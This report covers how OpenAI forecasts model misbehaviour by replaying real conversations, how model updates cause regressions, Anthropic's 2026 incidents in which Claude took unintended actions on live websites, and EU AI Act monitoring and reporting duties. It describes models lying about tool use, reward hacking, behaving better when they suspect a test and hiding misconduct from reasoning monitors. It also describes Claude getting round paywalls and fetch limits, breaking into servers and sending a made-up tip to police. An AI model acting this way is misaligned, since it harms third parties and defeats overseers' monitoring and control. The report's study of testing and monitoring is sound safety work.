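Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest, including the old model's reply.
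2. Have the candidate model write a new reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each, and measure how often each occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

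Suppose someone asked ChatGPT to explain a tax form, then to check a sum, then to draft a letter. If the software picks the second message, the candidate receives the explanation of the form and the request to check the sum, but not the request for a letter. It then writes its own reply to the second message.

The graders have to stay the same because a new grader alone can change the results. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. A newer version of Google's Gemini Flash Lite agreed with human judges more often than the older version did, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

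The candidate writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. A model that gradually becomes flattering over ten of its own replies might look fine in the replay, because the old model's replies had not become flattering. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns.

### The test on GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only the Thinking versions, which reason before answering, and only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They removed identifying information. They also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those uses.

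OpenAI tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content that it disallows, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the outcomes.

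Across the three releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7. When the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as an error. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. If smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

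### Forecasting no change

The simulation did no better overall than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of failures. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are some of its best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies:

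| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change did in eight of those 11 categories, but in only three of the other nine. Grouping the categories this way favours the simulation, because assuming no change must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 throughout the first group. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

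Still, a developer who assumes that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one gets no warning when a problem grows. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, early enough for a developer to investigate before release. A developer also needs to know how many of its other predictions to trust, both those that a problem will grow and those that it won't.

### Calculator hacking

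The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, which means earning reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

In the retrospective test, the automated audit detected calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have found it before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during this period. The result is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, and one success can't show how many rarer behaviours the audit would miss.

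The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Instead, it roughly tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because people use the new model differently. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations as well as on GPT-5.2's.

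Suppose a behaviour occurs 30 times per 100,000 replies in real use of GPT-5.4. When GPT-5.4 answers the same kind of conversations in the simulation, the rate is 10. The model and the conversations match, so apart from chance, the threefold gap must come from the simulation. When GPT-5.4 instead answers GPT-5.2's conversations in the simulation, the rate is 8. This additional 1.25-fold gap comes from differences between the conversations. Together, the two errors make the real rate 3.75 times the simulated one, but errors in opposite directions can partly cancel.

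In the actual test, the simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they have since replaced it.

Changes in how people use the models are harder to correct for. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. Replaying only the latest conversations might help, but they can't include requests that people will make only once a more capable model exists.

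### Failures too rare to forecast

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs at exactly that rate has a 37% chance of never appearing in a sample of 200,000 replies. If a service handled a billion messages a day, about 5,000 of them would show the failure.

Even above the limit, forecasts are unreliable when a sample contains few unsafe replies. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies about self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000. A sample of 200,000 would contain about seven on average, but four or eleven would not be unusual.

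Larger samples need more computing but little extra human work. Williams and colleagues also suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. For the rarest and most serious failures, OpenAI still relies on targeted tests and on red-teaming, in which people or other models try to provoke a failure.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

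Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, and OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

Replayed conversations contain few signs of a test because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests as tests. Its reasoning suggested that it recognised the traditional tests mainly from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

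The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of simulated ones and between 0.84% and 76% of the traditional tests, depending on the group.

These comparisons used artificial tests, including coding problems and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. They did not include OpenAI's own Challenging Prompts, which also come from real use and so should give fewer clues than the artificial tests. The replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts is therefore probably smaller than its advantage over the artificial tests.

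### Simulated tools for agents

Agents are harder to replay because they act on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

To test a new model for its coding agent Codex, OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. When the model being tested tries to read a file or call a service, this simulator writes a plausible response. It can look at the original session, a copy of the code from the time of that session, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. It can also run some commands in the copied code and return the real results.

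Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. They gave a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had it pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulated version fooled the judge 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate was 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. In later tests with a newer judge, the rate was lower, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model, and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

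There is some evidence that these forecasts work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the simulation predicted that Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of Sol, it saw increases of similar size.

The simulation predicted an improvement for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Astra for 34 such serious actions and Sol for 73. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance. But Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. If Astra behaved better because it suspected a test, the forecast is too optimistic.

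OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Removing those tasks helps only if the models write down their suspicions. OpenAI reports in the same document that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to reveal misconduct there. The monitor also relies on that reasoning to identify misconduct, so part of the fall in flags could come from Astra revealing less.

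### Forecasts in release decisions

OpenAI used the method on ordinary ChatGPT conversations before it released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. It forecast that Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of replies, up about 40% from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. It also forecast that Sol would give bad mental-health replies about 40% less often. OpenAI judged the rate of sexual content still low enough and released the model.

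Some of the forecast changes may be noise. OpenAI called a change significant if there was less than a 10% chance of seeing one that large without a real difference, and it did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, about two would count as significant by chance even if the models behaved identically.

OpenAI has also had trouble with the last step, checking forecasts after release. It could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because it had since changed the simulation too much. It did, however, run GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, and found that the simulation was off by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned conduct. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but not the effect of changes in use. Sol did no calculator hacking in the simulation, which is only mildly reassuring after the forecast for GPT-5.4.

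### Outside testing with public conversations

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, but they can replay public ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by people in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new replies in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

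*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail from a test of five models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations were recorded before that behaviour existed. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most relevant to agents as for the rest. Most of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

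Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned conduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, as one might expect, since a grader needs to know how unsure the model was.

They then had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat messages and asked an OpenAI model to judge the replies. Eleven of them also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mainly be measuring general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

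WildChat therefore lets outsiders make rough comparisons of ordinary chat. Only a company can check a forecast against its own users' conversations, so outsiders still depend on the companies to find out how accurate those comparisons are.

### Negative flips

Comparing two models' failure rates can hide regressions even if the rates are exact. Researchers use "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and "positive flip" for the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips.

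Suppose a million people each use an assistant for ten regular tasks, and an update changes the results as follows:

| Share of all tasks | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 77% | 3% | 80% |
| Old model wrong | 7% | 13% | 20% |
| Total | 84% | 16% | 100% |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but 300,000 tasks that used to work now fail. If these failures are spread randomly across users, the chance that a user has at least one is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, so about 260,000 people see a new error after the update. The new errors may also do more harm than the old ones, because people have stopped checking tasks that always worked and had already found ways around the ones that didn't.

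Researchers calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. Some divide the negative flips by all cases, which gives 3% in this example. Others divide them by the cases the old model got right, which gives 3% divided by 80%, or 3.75%. Published rates are therefore not always comparable.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured the effects of real updates by asking GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as changed only if the share of correct answers moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.5 scored 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 on average, yet it did reliably worse on 8.3% of the questions. All nine comparisons contained both improvements and regressions. Xu and Wu had chosen tests on which the models' results still varied, so regressions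 may be less common in everyday use.

Whether a change counts as a regression also depends on the user. Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the same test under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored small differences in format. Someone reading the answers might not notice these differences, but they could break a program that expects an exact format.

Asking each question once is a poor way to find negative flips because a model's answers vary. When Xu and Wu picked one answer per question from each model, they saw 175 apparent negative flips across the nine comparisons. These included only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions, fewer than half.

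Deployment simulation could help here because it provides the old model's reply and the candidate's reply to the same message. Williams and colleagues used the replies to estimate overall rates, but a developer could also look for conversations that the old model handled well and the candidate handles badly. The developer would need several replies from each model to tell a real regression from chance.

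### Making updates compatible

Researchers have tried to prevent negative flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that sets a maximum negative flip rate and trains the new model partly to imitate the old one, which risks copying the old model's mistakes. The paper itself applies a similar limit to a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions, so that it doesn't start declining questions it used to answer correctly.

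*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve the margin by which an image classifier scores the correct label above the others, because a slight change to the model can erase a small margin. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites another method, which blends the old and new models' parameters to keep most of the improvement with fewer flips. It also studies a case that none of this training addresses, in which replacing the component that searches for documents worsens some searches that used to work.

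A company that buys access to a model can't retrain it, but may be able to keep using the old version for risky requests. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for ways to identify those requests. They compared successive versions of small open models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign for multiple-choice questions. For harder mathematics and programming, measuring how differently the two versions rated the same answer often helped.

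On multiple-choice questions, low confidence worked well only when Sheng and Lu knew that the old model's answer was correct. On one set, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.85 with that knowledge and 0.59 to 0.63 without it. A live system doesn't know this, so low confidence also picks out questions that both versions get wrong, where switching back would not help. For some updates, the AUC fell much less on mathematics or programming tests, such as from 0.81 to 0.79 on one programming test.

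Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. This repairs some negative flips but loses some of the new model's improvements. Of the three updates they discuss in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or about three problems on a 164-problem programming test. They had also chosen the warning sign after seeing the results.

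## Claude's unintended actions on real websites in 2026

OpenAI simulates its coding agents' tools partly because an unreleased model with live access could cause real harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes harm of this kind. During evaluations and use inside the company, Claude took actions on other organisations' websites that nobody had intended. Anthropic groups them into four kinds:

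- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the cases, though the Philadelphia police have discussed one publicly.

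### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already in public use, sent a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that it wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that it asked the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields empty.

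Claude's instructions banned logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data and sending anything destructive, but not submitting forms. They covered only what their author had thought of. The ban on personal data may explain the empty contact fields. A person with the same instructions would probably have understood that they shouldn't invent a witness statement.

The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam. It had never reached the homicide investigators. They had not known about it until Anthropic told them:

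| Event | Date | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 81 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 83 |

The developer learned of the failure after 72 days (the time to detect) and told the people affected nine days later (the time to notify). The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Detection took almost nine tenths of the total time, so faster notification alone would not have helped much. Better monitoring can shorten the time to detect, while the time to notify depends on whether someone at the company is responsible for finding out who was affected and telling them.

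If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have spent those nine days looking for someone who didn't exist, or questioning someone who happened to fit the description. A developer can warn the people affected before it understands the cause.

### How serious the actions were

Anthropic says the cases it has identified had "minimal real-world impact". That seems a fair description of what happened in Philadelphia, but the harm was limited because the tip ended up as spam on the police website, not because a safeguard at Anthropic stopped it.

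Safety engineers call such an event a near miss. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that mature high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but no widely adopted system does so for AI. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, whereas the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development requires actual harm, as does the European Union's legal definition of a serious incident. A company that recorded only actual harm might leave the false tip out of its statistics and miss the chance to prevent a worse incident.

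Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions in those tests described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the internet.

### How Anthropic searched its records

An incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look for such break-ins in July, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The company searched transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did during a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. Anthropic had used an AI agent to get results quickly, and the agent missed a set of transcripts in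 which the model had internet access. The company found that set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator. It contained a fourth break-in, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those because a person reading one a minute would have needed about 77 working years. The search found the four known break-ins again and no other case as severe.

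Finding all four known break-ins shows with 95% confidence only that the search catches more than about 47% of break-ins, and only if those four resemble any that remain hidden. A search that caught just 47% would still find all four about one time in 20. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so a different kind of break-in might be harder to find. Claude may also overlook conduct that it would itself consider acceptable.

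Anthropic published these results on 9 September and discovered the false tip 19 days later. The two findings are consistent, because the tip was far less severe than a break-in. But a search for hacking can easily miss a polite message in a web form, so developers need to search separately for each kind of failure that concerns them.

### Persistence as an explanation

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to "persistence". It says that when Claude can't complete a task as given, Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

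One plausible source of Claude's unintended actions is training that rewards finished tasks. If an agent gets full credit for obtaining a file by a forbidden route and none for stopping at the restriction, training makes it more likely to take the forbidden route. Developers could test this by training two copies of a model identically, except that only one gets credit for stopping.

Persistence does not explain the false tip well, because no restriction blocked Claude and submitting the form was part of a task it had invented. Incomplete instructions and a random choice of live pages explain it better. If that explanation is right, training Claude to respect restrictions might not prevent another false tip.

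Mistaken beliefs about the test don't fully explain the earlier break-ins either. When Anthropic's researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked the systems, although it acknowledged a greater chance of harm. Anthropic also found that Claude stuck to the assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop and never tried to hide what it did. The company thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The false tip was a much milder failure, but it arose from a task unrelated to hacking.

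### Testing a whole sequence of actions

An agent's action takes effect immediately, often on people who have never used the system, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if someone believes it or acts on it. Philadelphia's police had not agreed to take part in a test. Nothing indicated to them that an AI model had written the tip, so they could not complain about Claude as Jacky Alciné had complained about Google Photos.

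Developers therefore can't rely on outsiders to report these failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That share is probably lower when the people affected don't know an AI system was involved.

Restoring an earlier model may improve later behaviour, but it can't undo actions already taken. The false tip stays in the police records until someone there deletes it. Reversing an agent's action often requires help from the organisation it affected, so notifying that organisation is part of the repair.

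Testers also have to examine more than the final answer. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarize a city's building permits. The agent opens the city's website, finds that the data costs $20, looks for another way to reach the same file, downloads it and writes an accurate summary. A grader that checks only the summary would give the agent full marks, and one that checks only the download would find nothing unusual. The failure is visible only in the full sequence, which shows that the agent knew about the fee before it found a way around it.

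To judge such a sequence, a grader needs a log of every action and its result, and the instructions and permissions in force at the time. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping such records but warn that agents' existing memory systems may not be good enough for tracing an incident. The logs can also contain users' private data.

The same failures can look common or rare depending on whether they are counted per run or per action. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled Claude's usual safeguards against hacking. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*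 (2026). With so few runs, the 95% interval is wide, from about 11% to 35%. If each run had contained 200 actions, and each of the nine had included one unsanctioned action, the rate per action would have been about 0.1%. The rate per run is more useful to someone deciding whether to give the agent a task.

A test for persistence should include tasks that an agent can't properly complete, such as a form that only a real witness may submit. Testers can count how often the agent stops and explains why. The test should also include tasks that the agent can complete, because an agent that gave up on everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

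### Suspending live internet access

As a quick mitigation, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). As long as the block works, it prevents evaluations from harming outside websites, even if engineers don't know why Claude misbehaved. The UK AI Security Institute has also stopped giving models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

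The suspension makes the tests less realistic. Live websites change without warning, reject forms, require payment and contain pages that a test designer wouldn't think of. Few designers would have included a page about an unsolved murder in practice tasks, and Claude came across one only because its pages were selected at random. A saved copy can't reproduce everything the real site would do, and simulated tools may respond differently from real ones. Claude might also recognise the copy as a test and behave more cautiously than it would on the real site.

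The suspension protects outsiders only from evaluations. It doesn't cover customers who let Claude act on websites for them, or staff who use Claude for their work, even though Anthropic's report includes unintended actions from internal use. If developers can't measure how often an agent misbehaves on live sites, these users may discover the next failure.

Anthropic could restore some realism by giving models read-only access, which would let them open pages but not submit forms. That would have prevented the false tip. It is not completely safe, because some badly designed sites change their records when a visitor opens a link. Anthropic could also build test websites with willing organisations, or require a person to approve each submission.

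Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that internet access for Anthropic's AI evaluations will remain off until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Taken literally, that condition is impossible to meet, like the Austin school district's demand that Waymo guarantee lawful driving. A measurable condition, such as 3,000 runs without an unsanctioned action, would be better. That might be enough for a small trial, but by the rule of three it would still be consistent with up to 1,000 failures in a million runs on live websites.

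Anthropic had set similar conditions earlier in the year, when it paused some training and moved teams to other work. Each team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

### Changes to training and monitoring

In October, Anthropic announced a change to Claude's training to "reduce the likelihood of further misbehavior". If the new training rewards Claude for stopping at restrictions, it could directly address Claude's tendency to persist past them. It might also make Claude give up on legitimate tasks too easily, so developers would need to test for both problems.

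Anthropic had already strengthened its monitoring after the break-ins. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier meant to detect models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly get internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking is especially valuable for agents because nobody can roll back their actions. But the classifier doesn't change what the model tries to do, so it is a mitigation even if Anthropic keeps it permanently.

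False alarms can make such a classifier disruptive. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions and each task takes 200 actions, it will needlessly end about 18% of tasks.

The classifier, as described, would probably not have stopped the false tip. Claude was supposed to be browsing the web, so its internet access was expected, and it did not probe or escape from anything. A monitor would have to identify what the form was for and detect that Claude had made up its statement to catch that failure.

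Anthropic also used automated monitors to review transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run with its own sandbox tools, which isolate a model from other systems, it found no case of a model breaking through to forbidden outside resources. It did find configuration errors that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Regular reviews of this kind could catch problems sooner if they also look for milder failures such as false reports.

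### Incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI has faced similar problems. Around the time of the false tip, its agents allegedly accessed the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, without authorisation during a cybersecurity test, according to ABC News. This incident probably prompted Anthropic's search in July, and it led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models, according to Fortune.

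Axios reports that both companies have responded with measures such as releasing models to selected partners first, slowing some releases and pausing some training. Slower releases give developers more time to find faults before customers do, but they would not have prevented the false tip or the Hugging Face incident, because neither arose from a customer's use of a model.

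## What European and American rules require after release

Most of the companies described so far decided for themselves how closely to watch their systems and how soon to report a failure. For some systems, the law limits that choice. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires monitoring, correction and incident reporting for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device and can approve some changes to it in advance.

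### Which systems and companies the AI Act covers

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment.

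A photo search or a shop's support chatbot would normally fall outside both lists. So would ChatGPT in ordinary conversation, although the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to vehicles, including robotaxis. Software that predicts sepsis would usually count as a medical device.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. These definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. If Epic sold its sepsis model in Europe, Epic would be the provider and each hospital using it a deployer. A hospital that built its own model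 and used it on its wards would be both.

### Monitoring under Article 72

The current text of *Article 72*, published by the European Commission, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. A provider that only waited for complaints would not comply. The article requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and the risk, but sets no sample size, testing frequency or error threshold.

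Deployers often hold the most useful data. A company that sells hospitals a sepsis model can't tell which alerts were right unless the hospitals share their patients' outcomes. Article 72 allows deployers to supply such data but exempts police forces' sensitive operational data, so the provider of a policing system may have to monitor it without the most useful data.

Each provider must also write a monitoring plan and include it in the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for these plans by 2 February 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced that template with guidance, due by 2 September 2027. The guidance will include a template, which the regulation's introduction describes as voluntary, but the plan itself is still compulsory.

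The change gives providers more freedom to choose suitable measures, which makes sense because a hiring tool and an exam-marking system fail in different ways. It also makes monitoring plans harder to compare, especially while there are no agreed technical standards. If the guidance arrives on its due date, providers of Annex III systems will have only three months to use it before their main duties begin.

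### Correction, withdrawal and recall under Article 20

According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring the system into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers.

Under the AI Act, a withdrawal keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall takes a system back from its deployers, removes it from service or disables it. An update that repairs a system while people continue to use it is therefore not a recall under the Act. But Waymo's software update was the remedy in a US vehicle recall, so recall counts under the two laws would not be comparable.

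If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes at once, even if it disables the system first, and inform the authorities. However, Article 20 does not require the provider to remove the cause. If a filter on the outputs makes the system meet every requirement, the provider has complied, even though the model itself is still faulty.

### Serious incident reports under Article 73

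A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these time limits for reporting it:

| Event | Latest time to report after becoming aware of it |
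|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These are outer limits, and a provider must generally report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or that this is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report and add the details later. Reports go to the authority in the country where the incident happened, or to the EU's AI Office in some cases, such as when a company has built a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model. If a deployer can't reach the provider, for instance because the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains.

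The time limits don't speed up detection, because they start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police and another nine days to tell them. Even if the tip had been a serious incident under the Act, nine days would have been within the 15-day limit. Only the monitoring duty in Article 72 pushes providers to discover incidents sooner.

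After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. It doesn't have to wait for permission, so an urgent filter need not be delayed. A sensible provider would save the model, its settings and its logs before changing anything, because an investigator's own tools can disturb the evidence, as with the compiler fault in Claude.

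For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If a sepsis model missed a case and the patient died, the manufacturer would have to report it under EU medical device law instead.

The Commission has been slow to explain the reporting rules. It published draft guidance and a reporting form in September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)), after the Act's deadline of 2 August. It had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) came out in summer 2026.

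### When the European duties begin

Commentators disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 apply. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, give 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

Article 113, which sets the Act's dates, supports the earlier date when read alone. It applies the Act from 2 August 2026, apart from the exceptions it lists. The 2026 regulation added later dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those dates cover Article 20, which is in Section 3, but not Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX.

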